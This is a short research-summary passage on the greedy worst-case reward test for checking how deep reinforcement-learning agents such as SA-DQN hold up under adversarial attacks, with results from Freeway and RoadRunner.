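For agents with a finite set of actions, Oikarinen and colleagues propose a test called the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, the program uses bounds to find every action that an attacker might induce, then takes the one the agent rates lowest. The computation grows in proportion to episode length, whereas the computation needed to check every possible sequence of actions grows exponentially. In short Freeway episodes, the two tests agreed completely at three of five budgets and in 37 of 40 episodes at the other two. In RoadRunner,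 SA-DQN scored 44,300 under a 10-step gradient attack but 0 on the greedy test. Loose bounds may explain part of that gap, since they can include actions that no real attacker could cause.
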